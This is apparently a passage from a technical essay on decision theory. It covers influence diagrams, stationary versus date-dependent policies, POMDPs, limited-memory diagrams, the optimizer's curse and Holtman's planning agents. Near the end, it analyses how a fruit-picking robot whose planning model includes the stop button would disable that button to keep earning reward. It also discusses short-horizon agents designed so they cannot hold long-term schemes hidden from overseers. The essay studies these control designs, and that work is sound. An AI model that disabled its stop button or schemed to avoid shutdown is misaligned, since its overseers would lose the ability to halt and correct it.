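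*The Fundamental Theorem* gives a second proof of the theorem, which shows more precisely what fails. The proof uses the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Under "harvest, harvest, fell" with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted counts are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for harvesting and 0.81 for felling. Over an endless future, a stationary rule that harvests with probability 1.9 / 2.71, or about 0.70, produces the same counts and therefore the same score of 5.95. Any policy has a stationary rule that matches its discounted counts in this way.

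With three years and no discount, the counts are 2 and 1, which suggests harvesting with probability 2/3. But that rule scores only about 4.93, because the owner sometimes reaches the end of the lease without having felled the tree. In a problem with no end date, the owner would still fell it later.

The end date matters less when it is far away and the owner discounts future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, felling in the last year of an N-year lease is always better than felling earlier. For leases of seven years or more, the best deterministic shared rule is to harvest every year, which loses 4 · 0.9^(N−1) compared with the best plan. For a fifty-year lease, the loss is about 0.02. Without discounting, the loss reaches 4 for a five-year lease and is the same for longer ones.

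Adding the date to the state removes the loss. "Standing, year 1" and "standing, year 3" are then different inputs, so one function can give them different actions. Grand-Clément describes the same method for finite problems, in which each period gets its own copy of the states and a stationary policy on the copies corresponds to a time-dependent policy on the original states. In the diagram, the analyst can replace each state node with one that holds both the tree's condition and the year, and leave the rest unchanged.

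This choice affects an agent that Holtman proposes as a safety measure. The agent plans only N steps ahead, so that it never begins a long project whose reward comes later than that. It makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first action. Suppose it manages the tree with N = 3 and knows how the tree behaves. With the shared rule, it plans to fell the tree and does so immediately. If the planning diagram includes the date, then with the same horizon and reward the first plan is "harvest, harvest, fell", so the agent harvests. It makes the same plan every year, so it never fells the tree.

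### A tree that may be rotten

So far, the owner has seen everything that matters about the tree. Now suppose that half of all such trees are rotten inside, which no one can see. A sound tree bears fruit in half of all years, and harvesting in those years gives a reward of 2, so the average is still 1 per year. A rotten tree never bears fruit. Felling either kind gives a reward of 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the problem has no end date. An owner who knew which kind of tree it was would harvest a sound one forever, for an expected discounted reward of 10, and fell a rotten one at once, for 5, which averages 7.5 across the two kinds.

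This is a *partially observed* MDP (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a probability for each observation given the hidden state. To draw one, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add an observation node at each step and remove the information links from the states. They also draw links from past observations and rewards to later decisions, because the past now carries information about the hidden state. For example, three barren years are a stronger sign of rot than one.

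The owner can summarise all of this evidence in a single number b, the probability that the tree is sound. A probability distribution over the hidden states is called a *belief state*. After a crop, b becomes 1. After a barren year, Bayes' rule changes it to b / (2 − b), so a run of barren years takes it from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/9. The next belief depends only on the present belief and the new observation, so the belief can serve as the state of a new, fully observed MDP whose solution also solves the original problem.

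The Bellman equation for beliefs is

v(b) = max( 5, (b/2) · (2 + 0.9 · 10) + (1 − b/2) · 0.9 · v(b / (2 − b)) ).

The 5 is the value of felling, and the other expression is the value of harvesting. With probability b/2 the tree bears fruit, which pays 2 and proves that the tree is sound. Otherwise the owner continues with a lower b. Harvesting once more and felling after a barren year is worth 4.5 + 3.25b, which exceeds 5 when b is above 2/13, or about 15%. Below that point the owner should fell the tree, since another barren year can only lower b. Starting from b = 1/2, the best policy is to fell the tree if the first three years are all barren, and never to fell it once it has borne fruit. This policy is worth about 6.59.

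A single function shared by every decision node again does no harm, provided that it receives the belief. If the owner remembers only last year's crop, earnings fall considerably. The best deterministic rule is then to harvest in the first year and after every fruitful year, and to fell after a barren one. This rule earns only about 5.20, partly because the owner will fell a tree that has already proved sound. Randomising helps here too, as harvesting with probability 0.84 after a barren year raises earnings to about 5.43.

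*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that, in partially observed problems, some best memoryless policy is deterministic wherever the current observation can come from only one hidden state. The tree fits this result, since only a sound tree can produce a crop, and the owner should always harvest after one. A barren year can come from a sound or a rotten tree, so the result does not require a deterministic choice there. The paper also notes that, unlike an MDP, a partially observed problem need not have a single memoryless policy that is best from every hidden state. After a barren year, for example, the owner should keep harvesting if the tree is sound and fell it if it is rotten.

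### One year drawn once

Unrolled diagrams grow with the number of steps, and analysts who use belief states usually assume perfect memory. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (May 2026), Sebastian Benthall and Alan Lujan propose a kind of diagram that avoids both problems. They want to model economies and computer systems in which agents have limited memory or must use resources to remember.

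They begin with a model of one period, which they call a structural causal decision model. It resembles a structural causal influence model, with two main changes. The analyst can restrict which actions are available, for example by preventing a consumer from spending more than they have. The analyst can also leave some variables open, giving them neither a function nor a probability distribution. These open variables are the period's inputs.

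To repeat the model each period, the analyst adds a discount variable and maps each open variable to a variable at the end of the period, whose value becomes the open variable's value in the next period. The result is a *structural causal decision process*. For the original tree, the open variable is the tree's condition in spring, which maps to its condition in winter, so one year's diagram covers any number of years. The discount can itself follow a random process, as in economic models where consumers' patience changes. In these models, the consumer's decision depends on the current discount as well as on assets and income.

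The information links also determine how much the agent remembers from one period to the next. Benthall and Lujan illustrate this with a consumer whose income has a lasting and a temporary part. The consumer sees only the total amount available and cannot tell whether a good month will be repeated. In the first version, the consumer has no memory. The second version adds a memory node, which holds 0 or 1, and a second decision rule for what to store in it. In the third, the consumer also chooses how accurate the memory is, and greater accuracy reduces utility.

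Suppose the owner stores one bit recording whether the tree has ever borne fruit. The owner can then harvest in the first year and fell the tree the next year unless it has fruited. This earns about 6.13, compared with 5.20 for the best deterministic rule without the bit. Tracking the full belief adds another 0.47, so an owner who had to pay for memory might reasonably buy only the bit.

Benthall and Lujan call their processes strictly more expressive than POMDPs because a process need not include a memory good enough for optimal behaviour. They argue this by example and do not prove it. If solving a POMDP always means maintaining a correct belief without using any resources, which is how they describe standard practice, then a POMDP cannot represent a consumer who forgets, and the claim holds.

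But the definition of a POMDP does not specify what the agent remembers, and work on memoryless policies, including the 2015 paper, has long used POMDPs for agents that remember nothing. One could also represent the memory and the penalty for storing information in a POMDP by making the memory part of the state, making storage an action that reduces the reward, and allowing only policies that depend only on the current observation. The advantage of the new diagrams is that they show the limits on memory as nodes and links, which an analyst can see and change, instead of leaving them to a separate statement about which policies are allowed.

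When Benthall and Lujan convert a diagram into a recurring problem, their Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions separately for every state and every outcome of the period's random events. This wrongly lets the action depend on variables that have no link into the decision node. For the tree that may be rotten, it gives 7.5, the score of an owner who can see the rot. To respect the information links, one has to choose a decision rule first and then average over the hidden variables. Their single-period definition does this, and there they emphasise that choosing rules is different from choosing actions.

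### Splitting a diagram

Benthall and Lujan also aim to reduce the search for a policy. Suppose an analyst can cut a diagram into an earlier and a later part, joined only by a few variables, which they call the *bridge*. If the earlier part has n₁ possible policies and the later part n₂, a direct search must compare n₁ · n₂ combinations. If the cut meets a certain condition, the analyst can instead solve the later part once for each value of the bridge, record the best scores, and use them as payoffs when solving the earlier part. With m possible values of the bridge, this takes about n₂ · m + n₁ evaluations. For n₁ = n₂ = 100 and m = 10, that is 1,100 evaluations instead of 10,000.

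Their condition is that, once we know the later decisions and everything those decisions observe, the bridge carries no further information about the later payoffs. This condition is sufficient for a valid split but not necessary. In their simplest example, a consumer spends some money now and the rest later, and the bridge is the amount saved. If the consumer also forms habits, so that high spending now makes the same spending less satisfying later, the bridge must also include past spending, and the later decision must take it into account.

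The three-year lease can be solved one year at a time, starting from the last, because earlier years affect later ones only through the condition of the tree. In the last year, felling a standing tree is worth 5 and harvesting it is worth 1. In the second year, harvesting is worth 1 + 5 = 6, compared with 5 for felling. In the first year, harvesting is worth 1 + 6 = 7. This method takes six evaluations, compared with eight possible plans for a standing tree. For a twenty-year lease, it takes forty evaluations, compared with more than a million plans.

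Splitting the problem by year works here only because each year has its own rule. Under Holtman's requirement, deciding to fell in the final year also means deciding to fell in the first, so we can't choose the final year's action separately. Including the year in the state lets us split the problem again and recovers the lost income, because the part of the function for year 3 no longer affects year 1.

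Hidden rot causes a different difficulty. It persists from one year to the next, so it belongs to the bridge, and it affects later crops in ways that the owner's observations do not reveal. A cut between two years therefore fails the condition. Replacing the rot in the diagram with the owner's belief about it, and actual payoffs with expected ones, makes the cut valid again, but the bridge then takes more values. A standing tree is either sound or rotten, but an owner who follows the best policy can hold any of five beliefs about it: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9.

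## A decision with many sensors: the cost of an exact maximum

The person with the umbrella had one forecast and four possible rules, so scoring every helper copy took little arithmetic. Now suppose ten weather stations each publish a forecast. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. As before, rain has probability 0.3, taking the umbrella is worth 70, and leaving it is worth 100 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The diagram gains nine chance nodes and nine information links, and Holtman's definition applies unchanged.

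The definition specifies which policy is optimal, and an agent may find that policy by any method. An agent that followed the definition literally would have to score every copy, and to score even one it would need the probabilities at every chance node. In a repeated problem, these include the transition function, which the agent would have to know exactly.

The ten-station diagram needs only 21 probabilities, one for rain and two for each station. A table for eleven yes-or-no variables without any independence would need 2,047. The number of copies is a much bigger obstacle than the number of probabilities.

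### Counting the copies

With k stations there are 2^k possible readings. A decision rule picks one of two actions for each reading, so there are 2^(2^k) rules, and each has its own helper copy. The last column of the table shows the requirements of a better method, explained below.

| Stations | Possible readings | Rules, each with its own copy | Evaluations, one reading at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
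| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, which has 309 digits | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with over 315,000 digits | 2,097,152 |

A computer that scored a billion copies per second would need about four seconds for five stations and 585 years for six. The count grows even faster when sensors have more than two values. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) give the example of a single decision with ten actions and four three-valued sensors. The sensors have 81 possible combined readings, so the decision has 10^81 possible rules.

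### One reading at a time

Nobody needs to score all these copies, because most of the work would be repetition. Changing a rule's action after one reading leaves its payoffs after every other reading as they were. Let x be a reading, w the weather and π(x) the rule's action after x. The rule's score is

V(π) = Σ Q(x, π(x)), where Q(x, a) = Σ P(w) · P(x | w) · u(a, w).

The first sum runs over readings and the second over wet and dry weather. Each term of the first sum depends only on the rule's action at that reading, so we can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. With ten stations, comparing two actions for each of 1,024 readings takes 2,048 evaluations. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex, 2011) likewise defines an optimal decision rule as one that gives the best action for each combination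 of observed values.

The shortcut works only if each entry in the rule applies to just one decision. The owner of the tree on a three-year lease could not use it, because the shared rule's single entry for a standing tree applied in all three years.

Taking the umbrella is better when the probability of rain is above 0.3, which is also the probability before any forecast. Each forecast of rain multiplies the odds of rain by four, and each dry forecast divides them by four. With the shortcut, the person therefore only needs to count forecasts, taking the umbrella when more stations forecast rain than dry weather and leaving it when fewer do. When five stations forecast rain and five forecast dry weather, both actions are worth 70.

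This majority rule scores about 90.18, close to the 91 that someone who knows the weather would score. It scores exactly the same with nine stations as with ten, because the tenth can change the decision only by turning a five-to-four majority into a tie, and in a tie the choice makes no difference.

The number of evaluations still doubles with every added station. No method can avoid this growth if it has to produce a table with an entry for every reading, because the table itself doubles in size. An agent can instead wait for the day's reading and compare the two actions for that reading alone. Holtman's planning agents, which replan at every step, do something similar, but they still have to work out what they would do in the states that might follow.

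### Working backwards from the last decision

Suppose there is again only one station, and the effort of reading its forecast lowers the person's utility by 5. The person first decides whether to read it and then whether to take the umbrella. The umbrella decision has three possible inputs: no forecast, a forecast of rain and a dry forecast. It therefore has eight rules, and with two choices for the first decision there are 16 policies.

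We can solve the umbrella decision first. As before, the best action is worth 70 after a forecast of rain, about 90.3 after a dry forecast and 70 without a forecast. These values are the payoffs for the decision whether to read the forecast. Reading it is worth 0.38 · 70 + 0.62 · 90.3 − 5, or about 77.6, and not reading it is worth 70, so the person should read it. This takes eight evaluations, six for the umbrella and two for the forecast.

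This method, which also solved the three-year lease year by year, is called *backward induction*. Write r for the decision to read, f for the forecast (or its absence), d for the umbrella decision and w for the weather. The best achievable score is then

max over r of Σ_f max over d of Σ_w P(w) · P(f | w, r) · [u₁(r) + u₂(d, w)].

Pralet and colleagues write both influence diagrams and MDPs with an end date as alternating maxima and sums of this kind. The maximum over d is to the right of the sum over f because the person sees the forecast before choosing, and to the left of the sum over w because the person doesn't see the weather. Moving it to the right of the sum over w would give 91, the score of someone who knows whether it will rain.

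In backward induction, we solve the last decision before we have chosen rules for the earlier ones, a difficulty the formula doesn't show. Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, give the usual condition that removes this difficulty. It is called *perfect recall*, and it combines no-forgetting with a fixed order of decisions. The decision-maker then knows the earlier observations and choices when making the last decision, so the best choice doesn't depend on which rules produced them.

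The method doesn't require perfect recall. Solubility, discussed earlier with the value of information, is enough. Van Merwijk and colleagues note that solubility is also called "sufficient recall". To test for it, they give each decision node an extra parent that represents its decision rule. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that, for each one, once we know the decision and what it observes, the rules of earlier decisions give no further information about the payoffs it can affect. An MDP diagram passes this test even if each decision observes only the current state, because that state contains everything about the past that still matters.

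### Two decisions that cannot see each other

Two people each choose a or b, or one person chooses twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The payoff is 2 if both choices are a, 1 if both are b, and 0 if they differ. Liu and Ihler use this example with payoffs half as large.

With an information link from the first decision to the second, backward induction works. The second decision should copy the first, so the first should be a, and the payoff is 2. Without the link, the best rule for the second decision depends on the rule for the first, and the diagram isn't soluble. If the first decision is a with probability p, choosing a for the second has an expected payoff of 2p and choosing b has an expected payoff of 1 − p, so a is better only when p is above 1/3.

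A natural alternative to computing the exact maximum is to start with some policy and improve one decision rule at a time, but this can miss the best policy. Suppose two decisions have a joint payoff of 2 if both are a, 1 if both are b, and 0 otherwise. If both start at b, changing either one alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0, so the search stops at half the maximum. Raising the payoff for two a's to 1,000 would not help, because the search never changes both decisions at once.

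The best achievable payoff is 2 with or without the missing link. van Merwijk and colleagues use a diagram of the same shape to show that observing a past decision can be worthless, because the decision-maker can fix the earlier action in advance. In this example, remembering the earlier decision only makes the best policy easier to find.

Holtman's requirement of a shared rule happens to help here. Neither decision has any input, so a shared deterministic rule can only produce two a's or two b's, and scoring both copies gives a. A gradual search could still fail. If both decisions choose a independently with the same probability p, the score is 2p² + (1 − p)², which falls as p rises from 0 to 1/3 and rises after that. Small improvements starting from any p below 1/3 therefore lead back to b.

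### Diagrams with limited memory

*Representing and solving decision problems with limited information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduced the limited-memory influence diagram for problems with several decision-makers or limits on what a decision-maker can remember. These diagrams drop the no-forgetting assumption.

Their main example concerns a pig. A vet tests it for a disease once a month for three months and decides each time whether to inject a drug. The breeder sells the pig in the fourth month, for less if it is ill. The test is not fully reliable, and the breeder keeps no records, so each decision depends only on that month's result. Lauritzen and Nilsson set the price of an injection at 100 Danish kroner and give the pig a 10% chance of being ill in the first month. The drug both prevents and cures:

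| Pig this month | Chance of being ill next month, not injected | Chance of being ill next month, injected |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20% | 10% |
| Ill | 90% | 50% |

With these figures, an untreated pig has a 47% chance of being ill when sold, compared with 16% for a pig that gets all three injections. Always injecting is therefore better than never injecting if a healthy pig sells for at least about 970 kroner more than an ill one.

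The third decision shows why the breeder cannot use backward induction. Before the third test, the probability of disease is 39% if the vet has given no injections and 16% if the vet has given two. The probability of disease after a positive result therefore depends on the earlier rules, which cannot be observed at the third decision.

If the breeder kept full records, the second decision would have eight possible inputs and the third would have 32. With the first decision's two, that makes 42 table entries and 2^42 policies, or about 4.4 trillion, but backward induction would need only 84 evaluations. Without records there are 64 policies, few enough to score individually, but three years of monthly decisions would give 4^36, or about 5 · 10^21. Full records would not solve the problem over three years, because the last decision's table alone would have 2^71 entries.

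Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, describe this trade-off in general terms. Perfect recall permits backward induction, but the optimal policy may then be exponentially large. Removing information links makes the policy smaller but can make an optimal one harder to find.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for these diagrams is *single policy updating*. It starts with any policy and selects one decision. It holds all other rules fixed and chooses the best action for each of that decision's inputs, one input at a time. It then moves to another decision and continues until no change to a single rule improves the score. The score never falls, but the method may stop at a policy like the pair of b's.

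For soluble diagrams, the method does find the optimum. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, prove that one pass from the last decision to the first is enough, starting from a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. Before starting, they remove all information links that the diagram shows to be worthless. In their example with four decisions, this reduces the largest group of variables that the computation must handle together from six to four. If each variable had ten values, the largest table would shrink from a million entries to ten thousand.

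For other diagrams, the result depends on the starting point. In the game with a and b, starting from equal probabilities leads to the payoff of 2, because a is the better reply whenever the other decision is a with probability above 1/3. Liu and Ihler warn that the method's answer can be far from the best. One remedy is to change several rules at once, which would solve the game with two decisions. But if three decisions must all match and all start at b, changing two at a time would still fail, and the work grows exponentially with the number of rules changed together.

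### Problems with no known fast method

For limited-memory diagrams, there is strong evidence that no method can avoid these difficulties in every case. Mauá and colleagues proved in 2011 that determining whether some policy scores above a given threshold is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

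The result holds even for very simple diagrams. No variable needs more than three values, and the diagram can be *singly connected*, meaning there is at most one path between any two nodes if we ignore the direction of the arrows. Its *treewidth*, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, can be as low as 2. In diagrams of bounded treewidth, scoring a given policy takes polynomial time, so the hard part is choosing among the policies.

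They illustrate this kind of diagram with a game about an urn. Players in separate rooms take turns adding or removing a ball, without knowing what is in the urn or what the others have done. Removing a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and adding a ball to an urn that holds two has no effect. The players win if the urn is empty at the end.

This game is easy with four or more players, because the last four can empty the urn from any starting point by playing add, add, remove, remove. The hardness result concerns diagrams with the same arrows but arbitrary probabilities. If each player could see the number of balls in the urn, the diagram would be soluble.

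Accepting an approximate answer helps only under certain conditions. If variables may have any number of values, Mauá and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the maximum, unless P = NP. If both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, a method can get as close to the maximum as one likes, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error. The pig's diagram meets both bounds however many months it covers.

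These are worst-case results. Mauá and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that builds policies piece by piece and discards a partial policy when another is at least as good in every respect. It can take exponential time, but it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method on random diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10^64 policies.

Fully observed MDPs are easier, since methods based on the Bellman equation solve them in time polynomial in the number of states. But a state made up of k yes-or-no features has 2^k possible values, so an MDP with a small diagram can have an enormous number of states.

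Partially observed MDPs are harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that they are PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states, which makes them at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that for such problems with no end date and no discounting, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy beats a given score. With a discount factor below 1, one can still approximate the best score as closely as desired by ignoring everything after a distant enough date.

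### When computation has a price

Holtman's approximately optimal policy, π⁺, is meant for real agents, in which exact computation is usually intractable. An algorithm 𝒜 takes the same helper diagram b used for the optimal policy, with its probabilities and other parameters, and constructs π⁺ = 𝒜(b). Holtman requires only that π⁺ do "a reasonable job" of maximising the expected utility of b.

The definition doesn't specify how close to the maximum a reasonable job must come. Single policy updating could serve as 𝒜, and in the game with a and b it might return the pair of b's. That policy has a *regret* of 1, meaning it earns 1 less in expectation than an optimal policy. Two agents with the same diagram but different algorithms may therefore behave differently, and a proof that every optimal policy has some property doesn't automatically apply to π⁺. Holtman uses only π* in the agent definitions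 to keep them compact.

Horsch and Poole (2013), in *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement*, propose an algorithm that always has a usable policy and improves it for as long as it runs. The algorithm starts with the best single action to take without observing anything. It then repeatedly selects a situation in which the policy prescribes one action and adds an observation that divides that situation into several. Their example is also about an umbrella, with a radio report and the view from a window as sources of information. One resulting policy is to look out of the window and consult the radio only if the sky is cloudy.

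The algorithm considers one extra observation at each step, which never lowers the score but may not raise it. With the weather stations, adding a second forecast does not raise the score. If it agrees with the first, the decision stays the same, and if it disagrees, both actions are worth 70. A third forecast then raises the score from 82.6 to 86.6. An algorithm that stopped at the first step without improvement would miss this gain. Running the algorithm to the end produces an optimal rule, but with two-valued sensors this can take up to eight times as many probability calculations as filling in the table directly, so the algorithm's advantage is that one can stop it early.

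Stopping early can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about expected utility. Horsch and Poole point out that when computation has a price, the policy that maximises expected utility may not be the one that is optimal when computation is free. Suppose each evaluation in the station problem costs 0.01 and the person fills in a complete table every day:

| Stations used | Score of the best rule | Evaluations | Score after paying for computation |
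|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 2 | 69.98 |
| 1 | 82.60 | 4 | 82.56 |
| 3 | 86.63 | 16 | 86.47 |
| 5 | 88.57 | 64 | 87.93 |
| 7 | 89.60 | 256 | 87.04 |
| 10 | 90.18 | 2,048 | 69.70 |

Five stations are best at this price. Computing the exact optimum for all ten leaves the person slightly worse off than ignoring the forecasts. But if the person computes one table and uses it for a whole year, the daily cost becomes very small and nine stations are best.

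Deciding how much to compute is itself a decision problem. We could tell that five stations was the best number only because the table included the scores for seven and ten. Someone trying to save computation would not have those scores. Horsch and Poole leave open when to stop computing.

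## A planner with a learned model: the optimum of another world

Every calculation so far has used the true probabilities. The person with the umbrella knew how often each weather station was right, and the owner of the tree knew that harvesting never harms it. An agent that does not know the transition function has to estimate it from experience. The policy it then computes is optimal for the estimated world but may do badly in the real one.

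Holtman represents such an agent with two diagrams. In the *learning world*, the agent acts and records what happens. It builds a *planning world* from those records and uses it to decide what to do next.

### Acting in one world and planning in another

The learning world's diagram has the states and actions of an MDP, plus a node at each step for the observational record. The record is a list, which may start empty or already hold data from earlier training. After each action, the agent adds an entry with the old state, the action and the new state. The diagram has no utility nodes.

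A learning function 𝓛 turns a record o into a prediction function L = 𝓛(o), which estimates the probability of each next state for every state and action. L is meant to match T, the true transition function of the learning world.

The planning world is a causal influence diagram of the future. It starts from the current state s, uses L as its transition function, and has a reward node at each step. The definition by helper copies applies to this diagram and yields an optimal policy, π*_p. What Holtman calls the *factual planning agent* uses that policy to act in the learning world:

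π(o, s) = π*_p(s), with L = 𝓛(o).

At every step, the agent learns a new L and draws a new planning world that starts from the present state. It then finds the optimal policy for that world and performs only the first action. A planning world is "factual" if it predicts the real future as well as the learning system allows.

If learning is perfect from the start, L equals T whatever the record contains. The planning world at state s is then the true MDP, unrolled from s. An optimal policy for this MDP maximizes expected discounted reward from s, so its first action achieves the maximum in the Bellman equation for s. The same is true in every state the agent reaches, even though the agent replans each time and may break ties differently. A policy that achieves this maximum in every state is optimal, so the factual planning agent is optimal in the MDP sense.

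The words "from the start" matter because Holtman calls a learner perfect if L equals T with probability one after some time, and an agent can do irreversible damage before then. In the tree example, with a discount factor of 0.9, harvesting forever is worth 10 and felling is worth 5. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether harvesting can kill the tree, which would leave it worthless. After n harvests without a death, it estimates the risk as 1/(n + 2), a common rule for small samples. If the estimated risk is d, harvesting now and felling a year later is worth 1 + 4.5 · (1 − d), which is more than 5 only when d is below 1/9.

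With an empty record, the agent estimates the risk at 1/2, so it fells the tree in the first year. With eight harvests on record, it estimates the risk at 1/10, so it harvests, and each further harvest lowers the estimate. Both agents use the same learning rule, but the one with eight harvests on record follows the best policy, while the one with no data gets half the best value and never corrects its mistake because it never harvests.

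Many learning systems take occasional random actions to gather missing data, and Holtman defines a version of the agent that does so. If this agent acts at random 10% of the time and is then equally likely to harvest or fell, it still fells the tree in the first year with probability 95%. A starting record from other trees or a simulator would be safer.

Even a long record can leave the effects of some actions unknown. Holtman points out that a prediction function can fit the whole record while ignoring the action. If the agent has only ever harvested, the rule "a standing tree will be standing next year, whatever I do" fits every entry. In a planning world with this rule, the agent can fell the same tree every year, for a total of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. The agent therefore fells the real tree expecting 50, but gets only 5 because it can fell the tree only once.

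Planning requires knowing what would follow each action the agent could take, but the record shows only what followed the actions it took. Holtman therefore requires a reasonable learner to make good predictions for every combination of state and action, including those the agent has not tried. To achieve this, Holtman proposes preferring simpler functions among those that fit the record, which would ideally include random actions. In the tree's case, this preference would make things worse, because the rule that ignores the action is simpler. Only some experience of felling, or prior knowledge about it, would exclude that rule.

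### The optimizer's curse

The imaginary income of 50 is an extreme case of a general effect. An exact maximiser picks the policy that scores highest in its planning world. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, so the chosen policy's score tends to be too high even when the model's errors average zero across all policies.

Suppose ten policies are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of their values have independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will expect to earn about 1.54 on average and actually earn 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main examples. The average overestimate grows slowly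 with the number of policies, from 0.56 with two and 0.85 with three to about 3.2 with a thousand and about 4.9 with a million.

The proof takes three steps. Let c be the policy with the highest estimate and b the policy that is truly best. Write e for an estimate and v for a true value. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because b is truly best, and the second because c has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression, which is the agent's disappointment, averages at least zero.

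Equal true values are the worst case for disappointment, but they make the choice harmless, since every policy is as good as every other. When the values differ, the best policy wins more often. The next table gives figures for three policies worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard normal errors:

| Gap between true values (Δ) | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best policy |
|---|---|---|
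| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper gave much lower figures for disappointment, such as 0.22 for a gap of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction tracing the low figures to an error in their simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about decision trees, stresses that the curse affects the estimated value but not necessarily the decision. That is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, but when they are not, the decision can suffer too. Suppose we add to the ten worthless policies an eleventh, whose value of 1 the agent knows exactly. The agent chooses it only if the other ten estimates are all below 1, which happens about 18% of the time. Otherwise it chooses a worthless policy it has overrated, so its average regret is about 0.82.

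The blog post also considers a decision that depends on which of several situations arises, as the umbrella decision depended on the forecast. Choosing the option with the higher estimate in each situation and averaging those estimates over the situations overstates the value of the whole tree, because the chosen estimates are biased upward in every situation. In a repeated problem, the bias also builds up over time. Suppose an agent has two equally good actions in every state, neither of which affects the next state, and its reward estimates have independent standard normal errors. Its plan overstates the reward by about 0.56 per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is overstated by 0.56 / (1 − 0.9), or about 5.6.

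In practice, planning errors are rarely independent, because the agent scores every policy with the same learned model. In Smith and Winkler's example, an analyst rates two equally good options, each too high or too low by the same amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the estimate for the higher-rated option is too high on average by half that amount. If the two errors are always the same, this bias disappears. For instance, an error about next year's fruit price would affect every plan to harvest next year without distorting the choice between those plans. The risk of bias is greater when policies lead to different states about which the agent has little data.

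Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior probability distribution over true values and choose the policy with the highest posterior mean. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 across policies, the agent should halve the distance between each estimate and the prior mean. With a prior mean of 0, the best of ten raw estimates would average about 2.18 and the winning policy's true value about 1.09, so halving gives the right expectation. The correction doesn't change which policy wins when all the estimates are equally noisy, but it moves noisier estimates further toward the prior mean, so the choice can change when noise levels differ. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment has no obvious answer.

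A planner's choice can also depend on whether it averages values or predictions. Suppose harvesting either is harmless or kills the tree half the time, and the two cases are equally likely. Harvesting for ever is worth 10 in the first case and about 1.8 in the second, for an average of 5.9, so it beats felling. But an agent that merges the two cases into one prediction function predicts a risk of 1/4 every year. With that model, harvesting for ever is worth only about 3.1, and the agent fells the tree. The merged model is wrong because a tree that survives several harvests is probably safe to harvest, so its predicted risk should fall below 1/4.

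### Planning for three years, for ever

Designers can also make a planning world inaccurate on purpose. The simplest example in Holtman's paper is the *short time horizon agent*, which acts forever in the learning world but plans in a diagram with only N steps. The designers accept worse planning in exchange for three safety benefits. The agent has no long-term schemes for overseers to detect, mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect, and people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness in an outright conflict with it.

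With N = 3 and no discount, as we saw, this agent fells the tree at once under a shared rule but harvests it forever if the rule can depend on the date. In the second case, it never completes a plan. Its actual behaviour earns 3 over three years, compared with 7 for the plan it keeps making, so it does badly by the standards of its planning world. If the real problem has no end date and a discount factor of 0.9, however, the same behaviour earns 10, the highest possible value. The optimal policy of the planning world and the policy the agent follows in the learning world are different functions, and which is better depends on the standard used.

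The form of the rule also affects how short a horizon has to be before the agent fells the tree. With a rule that depends on the date, any plan of two years or more begins with a harvest, because the agent can still fell the tree in the final year. With a shared deterministic rule, N harvests have to yield more than the 5 from felling, so the agent harvests only if it plans at least six years ahead. Shortening the horizon from ten years to three would therefore make the agent fell the tree under the shared rule but change nothing under the date-dependent one.

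### A stop button missing from the plan

For an emergency stop button, Holtman adds a variable to the learning world for the agent's mode, "go" or "stop". In "go", the agent performs the optimal action from its planning world. Once someone presses the button, the mode changes to "stop" and the agent does nothing from then on. The planning world has no mode variable. People in it may press the button, but the agent can still act afterwards.

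For example, a fruit-picking robot earns a reward of 1 per hour, with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, and its supervisors press the stop button at the end of each hour with probability 0.1. The robot could disable the button during its first hour, but it would earn nothing that hour.

| First hour | Value if the planning world includes the stop | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pick fruit | 5.26 | 10 |
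| Disable the button | 9 | 9 |

A planner whose model includes the stop disables the button, while one whose model leaves it out picks fruit, because in its model disabling the button would waste an hour for no gain. In the learning world, this second robot works until someone stops it and earns 5.26 on average. It could have earned 9 by disabling the button, but the designers want it to take this loss.

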